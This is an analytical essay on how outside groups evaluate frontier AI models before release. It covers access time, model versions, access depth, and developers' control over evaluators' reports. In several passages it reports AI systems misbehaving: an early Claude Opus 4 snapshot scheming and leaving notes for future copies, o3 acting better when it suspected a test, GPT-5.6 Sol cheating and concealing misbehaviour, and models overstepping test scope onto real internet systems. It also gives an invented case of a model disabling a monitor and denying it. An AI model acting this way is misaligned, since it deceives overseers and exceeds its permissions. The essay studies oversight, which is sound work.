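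The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for that model in August 2022, about seven months before its launch, but did not state how long each expert could use the model. Many also explored it by hand, which is different work from running a fixed set of automated tasks. The six months and the few days may therefore measure different things.

OpenAI gave METR more time later that year. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access to GPT-5 and better evaluation methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than before, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. She also credited OpenAI for sharing sensitive information. Because the time, information and methods all improved together, we can't tell from the GPT-5 evaluation how much the extra weeks contributed. OpenAI still gave at least one evaluator a short window in 2026, when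 SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5.

### Are the developers' reasons good enough?

A developer loses money and may lose customers if it holds back a finished model for a month. It also has to assign staff to answer evaluators' questions and keep their access secure. Charnock and colleagues accept that short windows make it easier to meet a release date and take up less staff time. The developer sets the release date, though, so it can plan for the delay and the staffing. miclchen reports that Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

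A better reason is that the final version of a model often isn't finished until shortly before release. If evaluators start 20 business days earlier, the developer may change the model so much that their results no longer apply. If they wait for the final version, they have only a few days unless the developer postpones the release.

Evaluators can partly avoid this choice by preparing their tests on an early checkpoint and repeating the important ones on the final model. METR used an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to look for broken tasks. UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final one. The developer has to provide access twice, and the evaluator has to redo some of the work. This approach works only if the first checkpoint arrives well before the second, but Apollo's two checkpoints came two days apart.

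Developers can also argue that automated tests need less time than they used to. This is true of tests that already exist, and automation can also help evaluators read a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with finding many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

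Automated audits still require human work. When Anthropic tested its automated audit on models built to be dangerous, it needed human reviewers to distinguish some of them from models that were merely unreliable. Under time pressure, it also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the systems testing Opus 4.6 and to analyse their results. Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case, but warned that staff in a hurry may accept code they do not fully understand. It also skipped three of the 40 hacking challenges in a public benchmark when testing Opus 4.6, because of infrastructure and timing.

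AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, says that at least twenty business days is "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", as miclchen quotes it. Two weeks may be enough for a small update to a familiar model, and METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a reasonable example. But METR concluded that the model was a small step only after testing it, whereas a developer has to judge how novel its model is before setting the window.

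## Which version of the model do evaluators test, and how much can they see?

A long access window is of limited use if the evaluator has the wrong version of the model. Developers often keep training a model after giving evaluators a checkpoint, and they add safeguards, instructions and tools before release. Each of these changes can make an evaluator's results misleading, though not all in the same direction.

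Testing an early checkpoint can understate the final model's danger if later training makes the model more capable, or overstate the danger if later training makes it better behaved. But safety training may only teach a model to stop showing a bad tendency without removing it, in which case the early test is more accurate than it appears.

Filters that block harmful requests during a test keep the evaluator from learning much about what someone who gets past them could do. If the developer turns the filters off, the evaluator learns what the model can do but not what an ordinary customer could get from it.

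The system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, can also hide an ability. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who knows the system prompt can better judge whether a model that fails to answer a dangerous question lacks the knowledge or is following an instruction to refuse.

A test will usually understate a model's abilities if it allows fewer tools or less reasoning than customers get. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (fragments of words) for each attempt at a task, the highest limit METR had set up to then. Performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so the limit probably did not distort METR's results.

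### Three OpenAI models

In 2023, OpenAI gave ARC Evals several early versions of GPT-4, but not the final one, and did not let the group fine-tune the model (train it further on data of its own). METR, as the group is now called, later wrote that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation and should not be considered to have audited GPT-4. According to OpenAI's system card, which METR quoted, the final version had improvements, such as the ability to take in longer texts, that were relevant to some of the factors limiting the earlier versions' power-seeking abilities. The early tests could therefore have understated the danger. OpenAI wrote that the group would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgment" was possible. The group did not publish any such experiments at the time.

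METR received the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but learned late that it was final. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the second one as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, two days after the warning, although the evaluation nominally took two weeks. The results in METR's published report date from after the warning unless the report clearly refers to the early checkpoint.

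METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, which solved the problem of mismatched versions. But no version of the model would have let METR answer a question it raised about future models. OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving fairly openly, which METR found reassuring. If a future model seems to misbehave less, it may be more honest, or it may have learned to evade the monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because doing so requires deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

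### Apollo's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found the snapshot much more inclined to scheme than any other model it had studied. In some runs, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo did not believe the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but found the rate of deception so high that it advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

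Anthropic printed this advice in the system card when it released Claude Opus 4. The company agreed with most of the findings, which matched its own observations, and called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. It attributed the behaviour largely, though not entirely, to the snapshot's severe tendency to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, which Anthropic had not yet corrected. It also noted that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and that some used unrealistic details, such as toy company names.

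Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based partly on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, it believed that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models in such situations. Readers therefore had to rely on Anthropic's word about the final model, because Apollo's serious warning was about a version they would never use.

According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests, so Anthropic could not have run the same tests itself. Anthropic could have given Apollo the final model before release, but the system card does not state whether it considered this. Evaluators have good reason to keep their tests private, since a developer could otherwise train a model on them, even by accident. Anthropic disclosed that it had used the tools from its automated audit to make a few dozen training exercises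 for Claude Opus 4. It argued that these were too few to teach the model much about the audit, and it saw no appreciable change in the model's behaviour. The argument is plausible for so small a number, but an outside test can avoid this kind of overlap.

Apollo did retest the model after release. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares the early and released versions on seven tasks. When the prompt gave the model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered, the overall rate of scheming did not change significantly, with the released version better on four tasks and worse on three. When the prompt stated the goal without emphasis or, in one task, gave no goal, the rate roughly halved but was still higher than that of any Claude Sonnet model.

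Later training had therefore made the model safer, and Apollo's original result overstated how much the released version would scheme without strong encouragement. But Anthropic had blamed the scheming mostly on the model's obedience to system prompts, and the model showed no significant improvement in the setting with the most forceful prompts. Apollo warns that results in that setting are hard to interpret because they reflect both the model's ability to scheme and its inclination to do so.

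Apollo is still unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious. It did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot, which safety level the company had assigned it, or which safeguards it would have after deployment. Apollo now describes the advice as a soft recommendation and thinks it should have asked Anthropic to investigate the scheming and do more safety training before deploying the model. Some readers misunderstood the original statement after the release, and Apollo intends to make its future recommendations more precise.

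### What each kind of access can reveal

An evaluator with the right version may still see little more than the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests and read what the model writes, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change all of the internals. Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model, such as its training data and the developer's test results, separately.

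They argue that deeper access mainly helps to reduce false negatives, cases where a dangerous capability exists but the test fails to find it.

| Access | Depth | What an evaluator might otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Black-box | Obvious dangers that would otherwise come to light only after release |
| Raw chain of thought | Black-box | Refusal or deliberate underperformance that looks like inability |
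| Helpful-only version, or filters turned off | Black-box | Capabilities that refusals or filters conceal |
| Log-probabilities (how likely the model was to choose each next token) | Grey-box | Answers too rare to appear in a limited number of runs |
| Fine-tuning | Grey-box | Capabilities that safety training suppresses and prompts fail to bring out |
| Model internals | Grey-box to observe some, white-box to observe and change all | Deception, or recognition of a test, that leaves no trace in the text |
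| Internal documents | Separate | Blind spots in the developer's own tests and weak points in its safeguards |

The benefit of log-probabilities is the easiest to calculate. An evaluator who can only collect answers may need thousands of runs to see a rare one. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can work out the chance of a particular answer directly. For an answer made up of the tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, it is

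P(answer) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₖ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ₋₁)

where each factor is the chance of the next token given the prompt and the tokens before it. This works well when the dangerous answer is short and known in advance, for example a choice between two options. It helps much less with a long task, because a model could sabotage the work in countless ways and nobody can list them all.

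Access to a model's internals matters most when the model behaves better because it suspects a test. This problem kept Apollo Research from assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model as it worked. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being evaluated, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only read the chain of thought would have seen o3's suspicion but could not have measured its effect this way.

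A model may also recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unwritten recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written recognition. Anthropic produced these figures itself, with new methods. Charnock and colleagues found no case, as of January 2026, of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). Their survey relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements.

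One proposal defines three access levels by combining the depth of access with the amount of information evaluators receive. AL1 is black-box access with basic information, which may suffice for a minor update. AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's test methods, and suits a model with significantly greater capabilities. AL3 includes white-box access, full internal test reports and details of the training data. The proposal suggests AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results. Even AL1 assumes that evaluators have at least 20 business days.

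On this scale, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was mostly AL1, since METR does not list fine-tuning or log-probabilities among what OpenAI provided. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI more insight into their safeguards by sharing several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters work and where they are weak.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers now, but warn that one kind of access cannot simply replace another. For example, an evaluator who knows everything about a model's training data may still be unable to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) through black-box requests. More access also takes more time to use, so a developer that provides hundreds of pages of documents for a one-week test gives the evaluator very little usable information.

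### METR's assurance checklist

For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR introduced an "assurance checklist" that asked OpenAI about things METR could not see for itself. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and the results of its monitoring were not misleading. The public report on GPT-5 omits some of the checklist's details and wording, but METR's Lucas Sato has said the omissions made no difference to the conclusions.

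METR published a fuller summary of the checklist it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It listed the assumptions its argument needed and matched each one with statements from OpenAI. One assumption was that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would make the results misleading. OpenAI stated that the relevant capabilities "were not artificially suppressed" and that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

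METR also had to assume that it had not overlooked a much better way of using the model. OpenAI said it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR further assumed that the model had no easy opportunity to sabotage safety work or security at OpenAI. OpenAI said it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR's forecast of how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months depended partly on confidential information, so readers cannot see what OpenAI said about it.

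METR did not verify any of these statements, although some of its evidence depends on them. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, partly with an automated monitor, and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. But if OpenAI had trained the model to keep any intent to underperform out of its chain of thought, the transcripts could have looked the same. An outsider would need to inspect the training process to rule out that possibility.

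METR's access to the visible reasoning came without "zero data retention", a guarantee that the developer will not store what an evaluator sends, so METR risked revealing its tests to OpenAI whenever it used this access. METR does not say whether this is why it examined reasoning from only a small sample.

Publishing the checklist is still better than publishing nothing. A specific false answer is riskier for a developer than saying nothing, since an employee or a later evaluator could expose it. The published summary also shows readers which statements the conclusion depends on. But Charnock and colleagues classify such assertions as the lowest level of disclosure about internal tests. At the next level, a developer describes its methods and sample sizes, and at the highest it provides full reports and transcripts. OpenAI could have supported several of its answers in that way.

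### The security case for limits

Developers have valid reasons to restrict access. The model is their most valuable asset, and an outsider with enough access to its internals might be able to reconstruct parts of it. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version, and an honest one might fail to protect its records of how it got past the safeguards. Evaluators that work for several developers could also accidentally pass one company's secrets to another.

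Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that developers can probably manage most of these risks. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers, have evaluators work through a controlled connection, set their accounts to expire, and log everything they do. These measures take staff time, and some advanced tools for private access are not yet efficient enough for large models.

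In the summer of 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which its models reached real systems on the internet during outside tests of their hacking skills. In one, UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to imitate a real attacker's conditions, and had turned off the filters against hacking. The instructions specified which simulated networks the models could attack, but not how they could use the open internet. UK AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services without permission, and the others involved another developer's models. UK AISI noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

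Irregular meant to isolate its test from the internet, but a configuration error left it connected. A model then broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's data, but its audit was still under way.

These incidents are a strong reason for careful containment when a developer relaxes safeguards for a hacking test, but they give little reason to restrict other kinds of access. OpenAI reported no leak of its secrets or theft of a model in either case, and an evaluator does not expose anyone to attack by reading a chain of thought or an internal test report. Keeping the tests inside the company would not solve the problem. OpenAI compared the incidents to a separate one at the AI platform Hugging Face and concluded that developers must also improve the security of the environments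 where they build models.

OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on the scope of tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation, but the review could give OpenAI more influence over how outsiders design their hacking tests.

### Two proposals for deeper access

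In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert start from the security risks. They wrote the report for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on discussions with 39 experts, including some from AI companies and evaluators.

The task force identified seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering with it, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure of information, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. It rated the severity of these risks for six types of access, ranging from sending the model simple requests to accessing the computers that run it. For each risk it proposed technical, procedural or contractual controls, and assigned them to the developer, the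 evaluator or both. The controls follow familiar computer security principles that evaluators should get only the access they need, for a limited time, and that everyone should plan for a possible breach.

RUSI's task force also wants developers and evaluators to use the same terms for levels of access, which is difficult even when the labels are shared. Hurel and colleagues adopt the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but move the model's raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2. If a developer reported that an evaluator had "AL1 access", readers would not know whether the evaluator could read it.

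Apollo Research says that to detect deception, evaluators need the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and a view of the model's internal activity. It also proposes that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders do not need it or that an alternative works as well. Apollo has a financial interest in this rule because it earns its income from such tests. It says less about security, suggesting isolated test environments but leaving the details to researchers.

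The two proposals are largely compatible, because a developer could grant the access that Apollo wants under the controls that RUSI's task force recommends. But the task force, which does not define how much access is sufficient, recommends a principle of minimal access, so an evaluator would probably have to justify each additional request. Apollo's rule would instead require the developer to justify each refusal.

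Parity could have made a difference with Claude Opus 4.6, because Apollo would have received an equivalent of the tool that Anthropic used to suppress the model's signs of recognising a test. But parity gives outsiders no additional access where the developer's own testing was shallow. Apollo also does not say who should decide whether a developer's reasons for a refusal are good enough.

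## What can a developer remove from an evaluator's report?

An evaluator with deeper access learns more that the developer wants to keep private. OpenAI has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements before it shares such material, and it reviews what they write before they publish. Forms of developer control over a report differ mainly in who decides when the developer and evaluator disagree.

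| Power | What the developer can do | Who decides in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Right to comment | Read the draft and respond to it | The evaluator |
| Accuracy check | Point out factual errors, which the evaluator has agreed to correct | The evaluator, unless the contract provides otherwise |
| Redaction right | Remove specified kinds of confidential information | The developer, but only for those kinds |
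| Approval right | Stop the report until it consents | The developer |
| Control over timing | Hold the report back until an agreed date or event, such as the model's release | The developer, until then |

An approval right gives the developer most of the other powers. A developer that can refuse consent can ask for any change and wait for the evaluator to give in. If the contract sets no deadline for a reply, the developer can delay the report by not answering. A redaction right is much weaker. A developer could use it to delete the size of a training run, but not the evaluator's opinion that the model is dangerous, unless that opinion would reveal a secret.

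### The terms OpenAI has published

In November 2025, OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators and described them as illustrative. The excerpts come from more than one agreement, since two call the evaluator a "Supplier", while the third refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" and makes different exceptions. An evaluator can rely only on the exceptions in the agreement it signed, and OpenAI does not say which evaluators signed which agreement.

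OpenAI's supplier terms let an evaluator use its results for non-commercial research, academic publication and teaching, as long as it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written consent. The evaluator must also submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure, even if the work contains nothing confidential. The excerpt lists no grounds for refusal and sets no deadline for OpenAI to respond. The wording also suggests that the evaluator keeps the rights to its work under some agreements, while under others OpenAI owns the work and licenses it back to the evaluator for these uses.

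The same excerpt defines confidential information to include every model, version and snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the public, everything such a model produces, and everything the evaluator creates or discovers by using it. A finding about an unreleased model is therefore OpenAI's confidential information from the moment the evaluator makes it. This restriction depends on whether the model is public on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish, so a release can lift it.

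The other supplier excerpt goes further and makes all of the evaluator's work product confidential, whether or not the model is public, along with "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". The only exceptions are for information that is already public, that the evaluator had beforehand, or that it received from someone entitled to share it. An evaluator bound by these terms would need permission to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve its report. OpenAI has let METR disclose this, and has made some of the terms public by publishing the excerpts.

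The researcher terms are more generous. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. A researcher may also include information in a noncommercial publication if OpenAI approves it in writing, or if it results from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. The terms also exempt information that the evaluator's staff developed independently, without access to OpenAI's material, and disclosures that a law or court requires. If a court orders disclosure, the evaluator must still try to limit it and allow OpenAI to take part in the proceedings.

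### An invented finding under these terms

Suppose an evaluator tests an OpenAI checkpoint in March 2026 and finds that in 12 of 200 runs, the model switches off a monitoring tool and later denies it. In response, OpenAI retrains the model and never releases the checkpoint.

Under the supplier terms, the checkpoint remains non-public indefinitely, so the rate, the transcripts and the evaluator's interpretation all stay confidential, and the evaluator needs OpenAI's written consent to publish them. If OpenAI describes the finding in a system card, that description is no longer confidential, but the evaluator would still have to submit its own text for approval.

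Under the researcher terms, the evaluator could publish the finding in about March 2028, two years after the test, unless OpenAI maintained that it was a trade secret. The rate of a dangerous behaviour hardly looks like a trade secret, although a transcript that shows how OpenAI monitors its models might contain one. But after two years, OpenAI would probably have released several newer models, and the finding would be much less useful.

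Suppose OpenAI releases the same checkpoint in April 2026. Under the researcher terms, the evaluator may put the result in a noncommercial publication without asking permission. Under the supplier terms, the result no longer counts as the output of an unreleased model, but the evaluator still needs written approval. The evaluator's work product is also still confidential under the broader of the two supplier excerpts.

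Once the model is public, the evaluator could pay for ordinary access and repeat the 200 runs. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that evaluators need no approval to publish tests they run independently on the deployed model. If the behaviour really occurs in 6% of runs, it would almost certainly appear again under the same conditions. But an ordinary customer may not get the raw chain of thought or a version with fewer safeguards, so the conditions might not be the same. The new results would also arrive too late to influence the release.

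A release helps the evaluator only if OpenAI releases the version they tested. If OpenAI trains the model for another week before launch, the March checkpoint remains a non-public snapshot. A helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse requests, also stays non-public, even if millions of people use the standard one. The terms are therefore least favourable to findings about early checkpoints and helpful-only versions, although testing these is often the best way to measure a dangerous capability before release.

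The public has a stake even in a checkpoint that nobody outside the company can use. A fault in an abandoned checkpoint may come from a training method that the next model shares. A company can also use a model widely among its own staff without releasing it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI reported that outside safety tests of its current model were completed only after broad internal deployment.

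### What METR changed after OpenAI's reviews

When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it had no right to tell anyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the tests as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, in which the group had no responsibility to disclose its findings either. METR has since published several reports on OpenAI's models, with notes on how independent each one was.

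OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 report before METR published it in August 2025. METR's Sato later listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum. METR had removed:

- further details and specific wording from the "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about the interim report that METR had given OpenAI six days before the release.

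Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a public document that was not intended as formal oversight.

The redactions still make the report harder to check. METR relied on OpenAI's answers to the checklist, so their exact wording matters. Longer extracts would have let readers judge METR's interpretation of the model's reasoning. The missing context about the interim report might have helped readers work out what OpenAI knew shortly before the release, although Sato does not describe what it contained.

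METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss also required OpenAI's approval. METR reports one material edit. When discussing whether OpenAI had given clear criteria for classifying a model as High, METR had compared OpenAI's published research paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference to the draft because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential.

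That passage concerned the only urgent recommendation that METR classed as partially addressed, so the edit removed evidence from a part of the review that criticized OpenAI. METR does not describe the difference between the two versions, and it may have been trivial. OpenAI let the criticism itself stand. METR still wrote that OpenAI had not published clear criteria, and that when METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

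METR's notes on independence are almost identical in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026). OpenAI had to approve both reports. In both notes, METR states that it made no changes to "conclusions, takeaways or tone" because of the review, nor any other change it considered problematic. This wording does not rule out smaller edits, and neither note lists any.

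METR wrote in the Codex-Max note that it could freely publish parts of the evaluation that depended only on *access* that was now public. In the Sol note, it wrote *information* instead of *access*. Taken literally, the earlier wording would let METR publish new results from a model once customers could use it, but the later wording might cover only what someone had already made public. METR does not comment on the change, so it may not reflect a difference in the contracts.

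According to both notes, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's main conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol was probably one of these, since it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had supported a more alarming conclusion, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing it.

The only limit on how OpenAI would use this power was an informal understanding that reviewers would check for confidential material. New managers at OpenAI could abandon that understanding without changing the contract. OpenAI describes the purpose of its reviews more broadly, as ensuring "both confidentiality and factual accuracy", and the published supplier terms state no purpose. METR describes its own agreement only as a standard NDA, so it may not contain those terms.

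There is no sign that OpenAI used its approval right to hold up METR's reports for long. METR published its GPT-5 report on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 14 November and published the final one on 19 November. But if an evaluator wants to publish on release day, even a few days of review take up part of a short access window. METR had to share its draft on Codex-Max only ten days after first receiving the model.

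The known edits suggest that OpenAI has used its power over METR sparingly. It allowed METR to report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and to disclose OpenAI's legal right to block METR's conclusions. But METR is unusually open about its terms and takes no payment, so its case does not show how OpenAI treats an evaluator that is less well known or depends on OpenAI for income.

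### What other developers allow

The Future of Life Institute has asked developers several times which publication arrangements apply to their outside evaluators. The options range from committing to reproduce an independent report in full to keeping the findings internal. The table combines the answers from July 2025, from the institute's November 2025 comparison of companies, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, and from the 2026 index.

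| Developer | Terms reported in 2025 | Terms reported in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approval for results from before release, none for independent tests of the released model | The same, and some findings stay internal |
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after review and possible redaction, and Anthropic also writes its own summary | Apparently the same |
| Google DeepMind | Its own staff write the reports | It publishes its own high-level summaries |
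| xAI | No outside testing (July), then publication after review and possible redaction (November) | No survey response |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Evaluators may publish without approval after release | No outside testing |
| Meta | No terms reported | No answer on publication |

Google DeepMind seems to give its evaluators the least room to publish. In 2025, outside groups chose their own methods for testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, then gave Google their analyses, raw data and test materials. Google's staff rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Google did not name the groups. In 2026, it named three of the organisations that tested Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the only publication arrangement it selected was its own summary of their key findings, and it said it has the final say on what goes into its model cards and technical reports. Google may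 still allow evaluators to publish, since it may have left out an arrangement that nobody used.

Z.ai's terms look the most liberal, but there is little evidence that it has applied them. In July 2025, it selected four options, including a commitment to reproduce an independent report without redactions, but wrote only that it intended to share its model with evaluators. By November, it had dropped that commitment and named one evaluator, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a government ministry. In 2026, it reported that it had commissioned no outside tests before release, so it had no reports to publish or withhold.

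Anthropic's answer is harder to interpret because the company chose "after company review/possible redaction", which could mean either a right to redact a report or a right to approve it. OpenAI chose the same option and added that evaluators need its prior approval for results from before release. Anthropic gave no such explanation, so it is unclear whether it could block a whole report.

Developers are not responsible for every omission. OpenAI, the most forthcoming respondent, said that some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, and gave some of the testing by CAISI and UK AISI as examples. A government institute may have its own security reasons for withholding details about hacking or biological weapons. OpenAI also quoted METR's statement that the review had not changed its conclusions, but left out METR's warning that OpenAI could have blocked some of them.

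### Do the reasons justify approval of the whole report?

The main reasons developers can give for reviewing a report are that it might reveal trade secrets, help someone cause harm, or contain mistakes. These are all good reasons to let the developer read a draft, but it is much less clear that any of them justifies letting the developer block the whole report.

Developers have the strongest case for removing trade secrets. An evaluator can't always tell which details would help a competitor, and several harmless facts may together reveal an important one. To prevent leaks, METR uses codenames for unreleased models and shows a model's outputs only to the staff evaluating it, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR warns employees that even confirming that it *lacks* access to something can reveal information. Staff may make specific points about a developer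 based on public evidence, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company is close to a certain capability.

Still, a redaction right is usually enough to protect a secret, because the evaluator can often publish a conclusion without all of the evidence for it. In its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had to guess how long before release OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use, and assumed 60 days. OpenAI later provided confidential information that made METR more confident in its upper bound of a 20-hour time horizon for the models OpenAI might develop over the following six months. METR published the bound and withheld the information. Readers cannot check that part of the reasoning, but they know that METR relied on confidential information.

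Sometimes an evaluator's conclusion would reveal confidential information. For example, a warning about the next model's hacking skills would reveal that the model exists. The developer could then reasonably ask for more general wording, or for a delay until it announced the model. But if it never announced the model, the delay would amount to a veto, so any agreement to delay needs a date after which the evaluator can publish anyway.

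Similar remedies work for hazardous details. An evaluator can report that a model gave usable advice on evading biological screening and leave out the advice. If the evaluator has found a way around a model's safeguards, even announcing this could encourage attackers to look for it, and the developer may need time to fix the problem before publication. Computer security researchers often handle software flaws this way, giving the company a fixed period before they publish. Evaluators are also sometimes better judges of what is hazardous than the developer. A biosecurity group such as SecureBio may well understand the danger of a laboratory protocol better than the developer's communications team.

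Factual accuracy is the weakest justification for a developer veto. Evaluators make mistakes, and a developer that knows how its model works is well placed to find them. But the developer needs only a right to comment, because the evaluator can correct errors and the developer can publish a reply if they disagree. A veto would also let the developer settle disputes about interpretation in its own favor. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted cheating as failure or success. A developer that could block any report it considered inaccurate could insist on its preferred counting method.

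OpenAI already relies on a simple accuracy check when it describes evaluators' work in its system cards. It sends the evaluators its planned summaries to confirm the facts, but decides the final text itself. For pre-release results, OpenAI therefore has the final say over both the evaluator's report and its own.

A better argument for approval rights is that developers might share less without them. METR supported its arrangement with OpenAI partly because the two could try out third-party evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. A legal department that can read and approve the final text may be more willing to hand over internal incident reports or a raw chain of thought. Many readers would reasonably prefer a deeper report that needed the developer's approval to one based only on public access. But developers don't always insist on approval rights. For METR's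 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared non-public information without a right to approve the publication, though they could redact or anonymise what concerned them.

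## Are evaluators independent once companies give up approval of the report?

An evaluator can lose its independence even when the developer has no right to approve its report, because the evaluator may need that developer's cooperation for its next project. The best evidence on this comes from three recent METR projects. METR had more freedom in them than in its tests of OpenAI's models, but each time it described limits on that freedom.

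The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The second was the Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies. The third was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which METR and Redwood Research examined how AI agents that OpenAI was testing came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face.

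| Project | What METR could see | What the developer could do to the text | What METR admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sabotage review, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal critique, and answers to METR's questions | Review it before publication (Anthropic changed nothing) | It could not publish some answers and had interviewed only one employee |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | The most capable internal models of four companies, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information | Redact or anonymise its own information, but not block the report | It held back some unflattering claims |
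| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 unredacted transcripts and the agents' messages to each other | Redact any non-public information and comment on drafts | Concern about discouraging developers affected its editing |

METR states outright only in the Frontier Risk Report that the companies had no right of approval. METR's agreement with Anthropic still required a review before publication, and they had the same informal understanding as at OpenAI that reviewers would look only for confidential material. Because this limit was informal, METR's freedom in that case depended a lot on Anthropic's restraint.

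### Reading what the developer removed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

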